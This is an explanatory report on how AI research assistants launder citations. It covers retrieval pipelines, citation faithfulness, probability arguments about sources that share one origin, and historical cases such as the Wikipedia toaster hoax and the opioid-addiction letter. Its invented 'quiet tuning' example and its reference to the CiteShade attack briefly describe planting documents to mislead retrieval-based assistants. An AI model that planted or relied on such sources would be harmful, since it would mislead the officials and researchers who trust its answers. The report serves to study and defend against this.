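# Citation laundering in AI research assistants and its bearing on scientific oversight

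## How a weak source becomes a cited answer

Citation laundering happens when a claim gains more authority than its original source warrants because people or machines cite or restate it elsewhere. Scholars, journalists and Wikipedia editors have long laundered claims, and AI research assistants can now do it too. These assistants are built on language models, which are software trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. They answer questions by searching, processing the results and writing a reply with citations. People ask them medical, legal and scientific questions, including questions about AI safety.

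### An invented example

Suppose two researchers devise a way to train language models called quiet tuning. They try it on one small model, and a bug in their scoring script hides every failure. They write, "Quiet tuning stopped the model from breaking rules in unmonitored sessions, though we tested only one small model." The first half of the sentence is false. They post the paper as a preprint, an article that has not yet completed a journal's peer review. ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints in biology, gives roughly this definition in NISO's *Why “what is a preprint?” is the wrong question* (2019), but concedes that it is imperfect and that not everyone shares it.

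A blogger summarises the preprint and leaves out the remark about one small model. A review article in a predatory journal cites the preprint; such a journal puts its own gain ahead of scholarship, typically while misleading people about its editorial standards. A firm that sells quiet tuning copies the blogger's summary onto its product page without a link. Meanwhile a respectable journal publishes the paper, a reader finds the bug, and the journal issues a retraction: a public notice that an article has such serious flaws that readers cannot rely on its findings. (That is close to the wording of the Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE, which *Amending the Scientific Record* quotes.)

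An official now asks an AI research assistant whether a model with quiet tuning can safely run without supervision. The assistant's report includes the line "Research has shown that quiet tuning eliminates rule-breaking in unmonitored models" and cites the blog, the review article and the product page for it. All three pages exist and contain the claim.

The experiment with the faulty script is the origin of the claim, meaning the first observation, experiment or assertion from which later statements of it derive. Sources are independent when their statements of a claim derive from different origins, and no two of the official's three sources are independent. Nobody in the story set out to deceive, but if the firm had invented the experiment and written the preprint itself to win customers, the preprint would be a planted source, meaning a document written to make readers or machines believe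 something false, whether as a test or in earnest.

The line is also an alignment-relevant claim, meaning it is about whether AI systems have the goals and behaviour their developers intend, or whether developers can instil them. An overall safety assessment, the judgement that an AI system is safe enough, draws on a lot of evidence, and a sentence like this one can be included without anybody checking the experiment behind it.

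### The question becomes a set of searches

The simpler research assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes an answer from them. A deep-research agent plans many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the agent's loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise, and puts products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit in this class.

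Software may rewrite the question before any search starts. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* documentation, deep research in ChatGPT uses an intermediate model that helps clarify what the user wants, then expands the request into a more detailed prompt for the model that does the research. Google explains that Gemini models generate the search queries when they use its search tool. If the official had asked for only peer-reviewed evidence, both the rewritten prompt and the short search queries would have to include that condition.

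Early results also influence later searches. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the query step as a function, Q = M(P, s, E), in which a model M writes a new set of queries Q from the overall plan P, the current part of the plan s, and the evidence gathered so far E. If the blog post turns up in the first search, its wording becomes part of E, and the next query may be "why quiet tuning eliminates rule-breaking", which favours pages that take the claim for granted.

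### Search software ranks the documents

A search system scores documents largely by how well they match the query. One common method turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A false passage about quiet tuning can match a question about quiet tuning as well as a true one. It may match better, because a confident one-line summary resembles the question more than a careful paragraph does. Quiet tuning is also a data void, a topic with so little written about it that one document can dominate the results.

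For each search result, Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists the page's address, its title, the date the site was last updated and the content. No field gives the author, peer review status or any retraction, so those facts reach the model only if the content includes them. The date doesn't show how old a claim on the page is. If the firm redesigned its product page last week, a finding there from a two-year-old experiment looks a week old.

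Retracted papers stay in circulation by design. In its *Scientific Misconduct* guidance, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wants them to remain public with a clear label, and COPE wants the retraction notice linked to the article in all online versions where possible. The label warns people who see it on the journal's page, but the journal cannot add one to a blog, review article or product page that draws on the paper.

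Developers using OpenAI's *Web search* tool can list up to 100 websites to permit or up to 100 to block. Such a list would keep out the product page. But it applies to whole sites, so it cannot admit a preprint server's sound papers while excluding its unsound ones.

### Passages enter the model's context

A model's context is the text it takes as input when it produces an answer. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so many systems split them into passages and include only some in the context. The model may therefore receive a paper's claim without the word "retracted", the authors' names or the paragraph on limitations.

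Filtering can remove more text. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the company's model Claude writes and runs code to filter irrelevant text out of the search results before they reach the context. A note about sample size may be lost if the code treats it as irrelevant.

Some agents add rounds of summary. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which reader agents extract information from documents, an aggregator condenses the extracts into a mini-report for each task, and a writer agent produces the final text. The words "only one small model" can be lost at any of these steps. Each extract carries an identifier computed from its web address, which guards against losing the address and lets the final report link claims back to pages. But the blog and the product page have different addresses and therefore different identifiers, which don't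 show that the firm copied the blogger.

None of these losses is inevitable. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it, and a model that opens the preprint may well repeat the authors' caveat.

### The model writes the answer

The model then merges its sources into prose. Hedges are easy to lose at this step, because a sentence that combines three pages tends to keep what they share, and the blog, the review and the product page share the bare claim. The phrase "stopped the model" becomes "eliminates rule-breaking in models".

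Human authors do the same thing, and medical researchers have names for it. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* uses "secondary citation", or "amplification", for citing a paper to support a fact that the paper took from another source. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for a type of lung surgery, quotes the researcher Greenberg's phrase for the worst outcome, "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone". The words "research has shown" in the official's report similarly make three restatements of one experiment look like a body of research, although restating a result adds little or nothing to the evidence for it.

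### The system attaches citation markers

Systems attach citations in different ways. The librarian Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, sets out one method in four steps:

1. The database gives every passage a unique identifier.
2. The model writes its text with identifiers only, and no titles or authors.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, checks that each identifier matches a passage the system retrieved.
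4. The software replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The method prevents the model from inventing a reference, so the cited work always exists in the database, but it does not guarantee that the work supports the sentence.

Other systems write the answer first and then look for a document to support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this generate-then-retrieve in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and point out that such a citation cannot reflect how the system produced the answer.

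The finished citation marker contains very little information about the source. An OpenAI citation has an address, a title and a position in the text. In Google's own example, the title is just the name of the website. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited page. A reader who looks only at these markers cannot tell a careful trial from a sales page unless the site's name makes the difference clear. OpenAI also offers developers the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can contribute to an answer without being cited in it.

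### Training memory and live search

A research assistant sometimes answers without searching. Anthropic says Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. These direct answers come from parametric memory, which *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) defines as knowledge a model learned during training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

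If live search supplied the claim about quiet tuning, readers can open the source page, and a correction there can take effect at the next search. If the blogger's post was part of the training text, the model may produce the claim without retrieving a page that readers can check, and correcting the post does not change the model's parameters.

An outside observer often cannot tell whether a model took a claim from the document it cites, because a model can produce a claim from memory and still attach a citation. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model might take the answer from the document and cite it. It might also produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the document because the words match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.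 The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Researchers who control the system can test whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact to a false value everywhere it occurs in the retrieved passages and then ask the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from memory. Someone who has only the finished report cannot run this test. A log of the searches would not be enough either, because it shows what the system fetched but not which text produced a given sentence.

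Abbas and colleagues hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim it agrees with but did not produce. That seems too strong for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, because a well-run trial is good evidence however the model came to cite it. Whether the passage produced the claim matters more to anyone trying to find out how a false claim got into an answer, or to remove it. If the claim came from the model's memory, taking down the cited page leaves it there.

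### Four failures that look alike

People who complain about AI citations tend to conflate four problems that need different remedies. The usual remedy is a support check, which tests whether the cited document backs the claim. A person can do this by reading the document, while software commonly uses natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one text implies another.

A ghost reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Early chatbots without web search often produced them, though Tay stresses that people have always produced them too, through typing errors and by copying references without reading them. A support check catches a ghost reference if it requires opening the work itself, because there is nothing to open. Under a looser check, a model that searches the web for the missing paper may find another article that lists it in a bibliography and treat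 the listing as proof that the paper exists. Tay says Google Scholar makes this worse by creating placeholder records for some references that it cannot match to any document.

Misattribution occurs when an answer credits a claim to a real, trusted source that does not support it. For example, the official's report might cite a famous laboratory's safety study that never mentions quiet tuning. The terminology is inconsistent. Tay calls this "citation unfaithfulness", which has little to do with the causal sense that Wallat and colleagues give to "faithful". *CiteShade* (2026) uses "citation laundering" more narrowly, for an attack in which a malicious document supplies the claim and a trusted document gets the citation. Support checks can in principle catch misattribution, but they inspect only the cited document, so even a check that flags the bad citation does not lead anyone to the document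 that supplied the claim.

A real source may support a claim and still be wrong. The quiet-tuning preprint contains the sentence about rule-breaking, so a citation to it passes a support check. Wallat and colleagues allow for this case, in which a wrong answer correctly cites a document that contains false information. Tay counts a retracted article, or the product of a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers), as an "existing" reference. A support check cannot detect this failure because it only compares the claim with the document. Somebody has to judge the source by reading its methods, looking for a retraction, or repeating the experiment.

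In the last failure, several sources share one origin and the answer treats them as separate confirmation. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It can be literally circular, as in citogenesis, where a publication copies an unsourced statement from Wikipedia and an editor then cites that publication on Wikipedia as the statement's source. A support check misses shared origins because it compares the claim with one document at a time and never compares the documents with each other. All three of the official's markers would pass. Sharing an origin is not a fault in itself, since a hundred news stories may report one excellent trial, but it is a mistake to count those stories as a hundred trials.

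Finding a shared origin means following citations backwards. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* does this for two often-repeated figures about farming and water. It traces each chain of citations to its end and sorts the final documents into four groups: those with data behind the figure, those that give the figure with neither data nor a citation, those that do not contain the figure, and those that could not be obtained. The method fails when there is no citation to follow. The firm in the example copied the blogger's words without a link, so the trail ends at its product page, and the firm looks like a second origin to anyone tracing the claim.

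## Why ten citations may be one piece of evidence

Three pages that repeat one experiment are weaker evidence than three experiments, and probability theory can quantify the difference. Suppose the official who asked about quiet tuning gave the claim a 10% chance of being true before reading anything. That 10% is the prior, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, turns it into a posterior.

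The likelihood ratio determines how far the probability moves. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If any one source would assert a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.2, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The official's prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, so a single source raises the official's probability from 10% to 25%.

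### Five sources with one origin

Likelihood ratios multiply when sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing what one source asserts doesn't help us predict what the others assert. If each of five such sources asserts a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.2, all five assert a true claim with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 and a false one with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The combined likelihood ratio is 3⁵ = 243, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 27:1, a posterior probability of about 96%.

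If all five copied one origin, they all make the claim whenever the origin does. The ratio is again 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the posterior is 25%, so the other four add no evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a general proof, using the example of a guru with slavish followers. When X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

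A blind follower agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so this second factor is 1 and has no effect. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

The official usually doesn't know whether the pages share an origin. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five do and a 99% chance that they are independent, whether or not the claim is true. The ratio becomes

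(0.99 × 0.6⁵ + 0.01 × 0.6) / (0.99 × 0.2⁵ + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 36

and the posterior drops from 96% to about 80%. One per cent sounds negligible. But five independent sources would all assert a false claim only about once in 3,000 times, while a single origin does so one time in five. When five sources agree on a false claim in this example, copying is the explanation about 86% of the time.

| Chance of a shared origin | Ratio, five sources | Posterior, five sources | Ratio, ten sources | Posterior, ten sources |
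|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 96% | 59,049 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 36 | 80% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 27% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% | 3 | 25% |

If there is a 1% prior chance that the sources share an origin, ten agreeing sources are weaker evidence for a claim than five. The posterior probability that the claim is true peaks at about 81% with four sources, then falls towards 25% as more sources agree, because each further agreement makes copying a more likely explanation.

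Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect when they modelled police identity parades. In the experiments they drew on, eyewitnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% of the time. They added a small chance that the police had run the parade badly, so that every witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are biased in this way and the prior is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. As more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt eventually falls back to the prior, because a biased parade carries no information, whereas a shared origin still carries a ratio of 3.

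### When the assumptions fail

In the calculation, true and false claims were equally likely to spread by copying. But false claims may be copied more often, for example when a company promotes them to sell a product. If the chance of a shared origin is 5% for false claims and 1% for true ones, the ratio for five sources falls from 36 to about 8 and the posterior falls to 47%. Swapping the two percentages, which might suit a sound trial that every newspaper reports, raises the posterior only slightly above the original result, to 83%.

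It also assumed that the copiers repeated claims without checking them, and philosophers have argued over how often that happens. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies to Goldman that the principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman does allow for followers who check. Suppose each of four copiers passes on every true claim but catches half of the false ones, and that their checks are independent. Each copier then contributes a ratio of 2, and the five sources give 3 × 2⁴ = 48, a posterior of 84%, even though there was only one experiment. A restatement therefore adds evidence when the person making it did something that could have stopped them had the claim been false. Goldman thinks a novice may sometimes presume that scientists have done this, because they criticise one another, but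 he rejects a general presumption that experts are independent, because people in one field often learn from the same third party.

*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) shows that mathematics alone cannot settle the question. Finnur Dellsén had offered a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Wright points out that the proof assumes dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a truth. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under that assumption all their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If the two groups are instead equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses. In the official's case, blind copying weakens the evidence because it makes unanimous assertion about 8 times as likely if the claim is true but 625 times as likely if it is false.

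Separate origins don't guarantee independence either. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, even though none of the millions copied anyone. Barnett's rule is that agreement counts as one opinion if an observer could have predicted it with certainty. By that rule, agreement among five laboratories that test quiet tuning with the same faulty script would count as one opinion. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three AI agents that share a model family or retrieval corpus may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

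Barnett also describes someone who polls three reliable friends and adopts the majority answer. That person's answer may be the most reliable of the four, but it adds nothing for anyone who already knows the other three. Likewise, a review article that only tallies earlier papers adds no evidence for a reader who already knows what those papers found.

Some copies add a little evidence because copying is unreliable. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe two friends who predict a thunderstorm from weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. The listener starts at 50%, and one friend's report raises that to 68%. A second report raises it to 82% if the friends used different forecasts and to 76% if they used the same one. With a shared forecast, the second report only makes the listener more confident about what the forecast was, so it can never raise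 the figure past the 80% they would reach by reading the forecast themselves. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) concludes that software that counts each source once, a common remedy for double counting, discards some evidence when repeats are noisy. In the storm example, this method would leave the listener at 68%.

Pilditch and colleagues are more pessimistic about merged reports. Suppose the two friends talk only to a third, Danny, who passes on a single verdict. The usual tool for such problems is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The listener can't use it to calculate how much to discount Danny's verdict for a shared forecast, because the listener must first enter the probabilities of Danny's responses, and those numbers must already include any discount. Someone who reads only an assistant's summary is in much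 the same position as Danny's listener.

### Independent experiments behind a filter

This also assumes that the official sees the sources that deny the claim as well as those that assert it. If a search would find five supporting pages for any claim, true or false, then finding them is no evidence that the claim is true. Scientific publishing also filters out sources that deny a claim, but to a lesser degree.

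Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model a community that repeatedly tests a claim until it accepts or rejects it. One of their examples uses the official's numbers, a 10% prior and experiments that come out positive with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Researchers in the example publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. Such a low publication rate for negative results is realistic for some fields. Of 38 positive antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative studies, three were published as negative and five as positive.

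Under this filter, about 94% of the published tests of a true claim are positive, and so are about 71% of the published tests of a false one. The ratio for a published positive result is therefore about 1.3, but a reader who ignores the filter would use 3. Five positive papers from five separate experiments give a ratio of 3.9 and a posterior of 30%, barely better than five copies of one. A published failure should divide the odds by about 4.6, but a reader who ignores the filter would divide them by only 2. Nissen and colleagues assume that readers ignore the filter, and in this example the community will probably accept the false claim as fact.

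### The null result gap

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) applies the worry about publication bias to AI scientist systems, which search the literature, generate hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write and review papers. The paper defines a null result gap, Δ, as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. If psychology journals present 92% of hypotheses as successful and 36% replicate, Δ is 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates Δ at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

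The drug-discovery estimate draws on a project at the biotechnology firm Amgen. Chauhan says scientists there reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, but Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported 6 of 53, which is 11%. Chauhan seems to have mistaken the percentage for the count, an error that a support check would catch. The correct figure would make the gap wider. But Amgen had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, so its failure rate is a poor guide to drug research as a whole.

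Chauhan then supposes that an AI pipeline enlarges the gap in three stages. Retrieval favours papers that support the hypothesis (a multiplier of 1.4), generation turns mixed evidence into a confident story (1.3), and automated evaluation rewards fluent, positive claims (1.2). The product, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18, is the amplification index.

Chauhan chose these multipliers and did not measure them in any pipeline, as the paper acknowledges. Their links to the studies behind them are loose:

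- Support for the 1.4 comes partly from a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to reach publication than null ones. That is publication bias, which Δ already includes, so the index may count it twice.
- The 1.3 rests on evidence that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of summaries. A claim can become broader without becoming more positive.
- For the 1.2, Chauhan cites AI judges that prefer longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Neither habit favours a positive finding unless positive findings tend to be longer or to come first.

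The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can only show amplification or no change. Chauhan offers lower settings as a check, with products of 1.52 and 1.33, but they cannot test whether amplification happens. A pipeline built to look for failed replications might well have a retrieval multiplier below 1, which the definition does not allow.

The paper also gives the index two meanings. In one place it is the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and in another it is that product times the psychology gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. The second figure cannot be a gap, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan calls it a sign of saturation, which leaves unclear what measurement could check it.

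Multiplying the three figures treats the stages as independent. Chauhan expects the biases to reinforce one another, so the true amplification may be larger than the index. It could equally be smaller, because if retrieval returns only positive papers, the writing stage has no negative findings to omit. Chauhan's argument that bias is amplified is still plausible. The proposed remedies, including a score that penalises unflagged citations of retracted papers, don't depend on the figure of 2.18.

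### When outputs become sources

The index describes one pass through a pipeline, but Chauhan is more concerned that the outputs return to the literature as preprints, cited papers or training data, and that Δ grows with each cycle. Chauhan calls it replication laundering when one AI system cites another's claim as prior evidence and the claim then reappears as a confirmation. With the official's numbers, a preprint and two AI-written reviews that only repeat it should leave the posterior at 25%, but a reader who counts them as three findings arrives at 75%.

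Chauhan gives no equation for this growth and concedes that the support for replication laundering is structural, not direct. The precedent among human researchers is better documented. Begley and Ellis report that some papers Amgen could not reproduce had started entire fields, with hundreds of later publications that built on the original observation without trying to confirm it.

The speed of such a loop would depend partly on how AI systems weigh repetition. The experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* suggest that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But models weighed a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticated that source. They also adopted a source's error more often when the error matched an answer they already found plausible. Models may therefore readily accept a false claim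 that is common in their training text when a search returns it.

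## The record from Wikipedia, preprints and weak journals

People were laundering citations long before AI systems could search the web. Some of the best-documented cases come from Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its articles, so anyone can look up when a false statement first appeared. In scientific publishing, researchers have to trace such statements through reference lists.

### Two invented facts on Wikipedia

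The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word citogenesis, a pun on cytogenesis (the formation of biological cells), in a November 2011 strip of his web comic xkcd. The strip adds a last step to the loop between Wikipedia and a publication, in which other writers repeat the invented fact once it has a proper source and so produce more sources.

A joke nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, went through the whole process. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student from New York edited the animal's Wikipedia article to say that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark. He meant it as a private joke and gave no source. On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Wikipedia editors later cited the *Telegraph* story as evidence for the nickname. The name also appeared in a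 book from the University of Chicago Press and a scholarly work from Cambridge University Press. In May 2014 the *New Yorker* traced it to the student.

The four newspapers seem to have drawn on the same study of exotic animals, since the *Express* and the *Metro* gave the same count of about ten coatis in Cumbria. A reader who took them for four independent sources for the nickname would have been wrong in 2010. But a claim about a nickname becomes true if enough people use the nickname, and some people now do call coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

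No amount of repetition could make the second case true. It concerns the inventor of the electric toaster.

- On 6 February 2012 a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned his class not to use Wikipedia as a source. He mentioned that a friend of his appeared in its article on toasters, falsely, as the inventor. After the lecture a student replaced the friend's name with that of a classmate, Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.
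- In February 2013 the same student wrote a separate biography of MacMasters. He illustrated it with a photograph of himself that he had altered to look Victorian. Over the next few years he and other editors added details, including a fatal kitchen fire.
- The *Scotsman*, the *Mirror*, museums, government bodies and several books repeated the story. The student and others then cited some of these on Wikipedia as sources for the biography.
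- During the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, organisations with Scottish Government funding used MacMasters as evidence that an independent Scotland could succeed. Later the Bank of England asked the public who should appear on its £50 note, and MacMasters was one of the 989 eligible names.
- In July 2022 a teenager in Kent looked up MacMasters after a teacher mentioned him, thought the photograph looked edited, and said so on Reddit. Someone who saw the post alerted Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, whose members worked out that the whole article was a hoax. Wikipedia's editors marked it for deletion and blocked the student's account.

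The biography was a planted source that lasted more than nine years. A support check would not have exposed it, because the newspapers and books did say that MacMasters invented the toaster. The photograph gave it away. The student said afterwards that plenty of people had already known it was a hoax, so knowing about the error was evidently not enough to get it removed.

A laundered fact can be hard to correct even when editors want to fix it. In 2009 somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to the Wikipedia article on a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were told several times that the right year was 1989. But Wikipedia editors generally treat the BBC as reliable, so the wrong year was hard to remove. The right year returned for good only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, covered the mistake in 2019 and gave editors a source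 to cite.

These histories show that the loop happens and can run for a decade, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. We know only about the cases somebody caught, and a funny hoax is more likely to get into a newspaper than a wrong percentage in an article on soil chemistry. The collection also omits invented facts that an editor deleted within the hour, so it probably makes the typical invented fact look more durable than it is.

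### Wikipedia's effect on scientific papers

An experiment can avoid this selection problem. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether new Wikipedia articles change what chemists write. They measured wording rather than citations, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly. Universities discourage citing it, and an author who finds a fact in an encyclopedia may conclude that it is too well known to need a reference.

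PhD students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. In January 2015 Thompson and Hanley uploaded about half of them, chosen at random, and held back the rest as a control group. They then compared each article with chemistry papers published in Elsevier journals before and after the upload. They measured cosine similarity, which is higher when two documents use the same words in similar proportions.

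Average similarity started at about 1.48%. It fell by 0.026 percentage points for the held-back articles, as chemists moved on to other topics, and rose slightly for the uploaded ones. The difference between the two changes was 0.033 percentage points, or about 2% of the starting level, which is small but statistically significant. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the study, puts the effect at roughly one word in every 830 in related papers.

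The change was concentrated in the papers closest to each topic. Thompson and Hanley calculate that an average upload influenced about 41 Elsevier papers "to some extent", or about 250 papers across all publishers. They extrapolate the second figure by assuming that other publishers' authors respond in the same way.

Introductions changed more than any other section, with an estimated effect more than twice that for methods sections. Chemists apparently used Wikipedia more for background and context than for laboratory procedure. This matters for citation laundering because authors use introductions to state what "is known" without having tested it themselves.

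The papers that the uploaded articles listed as references also gained citations. Under one statistical model they received 91% more than the papers listed in the held-back articles, but under another the difference could have been chance. Thompson and Hanley concede that some of the extra citations may come from people who read only the Wikipedia article. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* calls this habit an "invisible triangular citation", in which an author learns of a paper through an intermediary and cites it without mentioning the intermediary. Anyone who later follows the references will find no sign that Wikipedia was involved.

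The uploaded articles were honest summaries by people who knew the subject, so the experiment does not show whether chemists would have absorbed a false claim as easily or noticed the error. Its evidence is also limited to chemistry, because a second batch of 45 articles on econometrics attracted too few readers for a useful test.

### How a claim about muscle disease gained authority

Specialists can launder a claim among themselves without an encyclopedia. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle, patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected the English-language papers in the medical index PubMed that addressed this belief, up to October 2007. He found 242 papers, linked by 675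 citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the claim.

Four influential papers had experimental data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

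The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received the other 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so hostility to rival laboratories does not explain the pattern. The laboratory's members never cited one of their own critical papers, though they cited other experimental papers about beta-amyloid 104 times.

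Greenberg gave names to several ways in which authors distorted the record.

| Greenberg's term | What authors do | Example from the beta-amyloid papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Papers on animal and cell models made 31 of their 32 citations to the four supportive papers |
| Amplification | Cite reviews and other papers that have no data on the claim | 95% of all citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
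| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers treated a study as confirmation although it found no beta-amyloid in three of its five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that come first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | 9 of 37 citations for the statement that beta-amyloid comes first |
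| Back-door invention | Cite brief abstracts as if they were full papers | Seven papers did this, in 17 citations |

A support check could catch diversion and dead-end citations (the latter would be misattribution in this report's terms). It could also catch transmutation if the checker paid attention to words like "may". It would miss citation bias, because every citation in the paper could be accurate. It would also miss amplification, because the cited reviews do state the claim.

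A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly in any busy field, including one whose central claim is true, so the larger figure is less alarming than it looks. For example, if a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths. The share of paths that pass through particular papers is more informative. A single review was on 63% of all paths, compared with about 2% for other papers picked at random.

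Greenberg also ranked the papers with an algorithm that identifies "authorities" from the pattern of links alone, which he compares to the way many search engines find authoritative web pages. All ten of the top papers supported the claim, and six of them had no data on it. He then simulated a network in which authors who cited the supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected critical papers became authorities too. A search tool that ranks papers by citations would have reproduced the field's bias even if nobody had planted a document.

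His method can show that papers stated the claim more confidently than the evidence justified, which can happen even when a claim is true. It cannot test whether the claim is true. He also studied only one claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so the 94% cannot be used to estimate how lopsided citations usually are. Classifying what a sentence supports takes judgement, and a colleague checked only 17% of the papers, although these included all the ones with experimental data.

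All of this can happen without dishonesty. Greenberg suggests that the belief may have spread through an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view rather than their own information. Many authors may never have heard of the critical papers, which no review mentioned. Researchers also had incentives to repeat the belief. Eight of the nine funded US National Institutes of Health grant proposals that Greenberg obtained contained citation bias or invented support.

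### A five-sentence letter about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. Among the patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented new cases. The letter was five sentences long and had no data on people who took the drugs at home for months or years.

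A Canadian group including David Juurlink, who researches drug safety at the University of Toronto, counted the letter's citations up to the end of March 2017 and published the results in the same journal. They found 608, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Of the citing works, 72% used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so at least 53% must have done both. One paper from 1998 claimed that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

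Unlike the toaster hoax, this failure involved a real source. It appeared in a leading journal, and nobody has shown that its count was wrong, but authors cited it as evidence on a question it had not addressed. A checker who read only the title would have confirmed most of their citations, because the title does not mention hospitals either.

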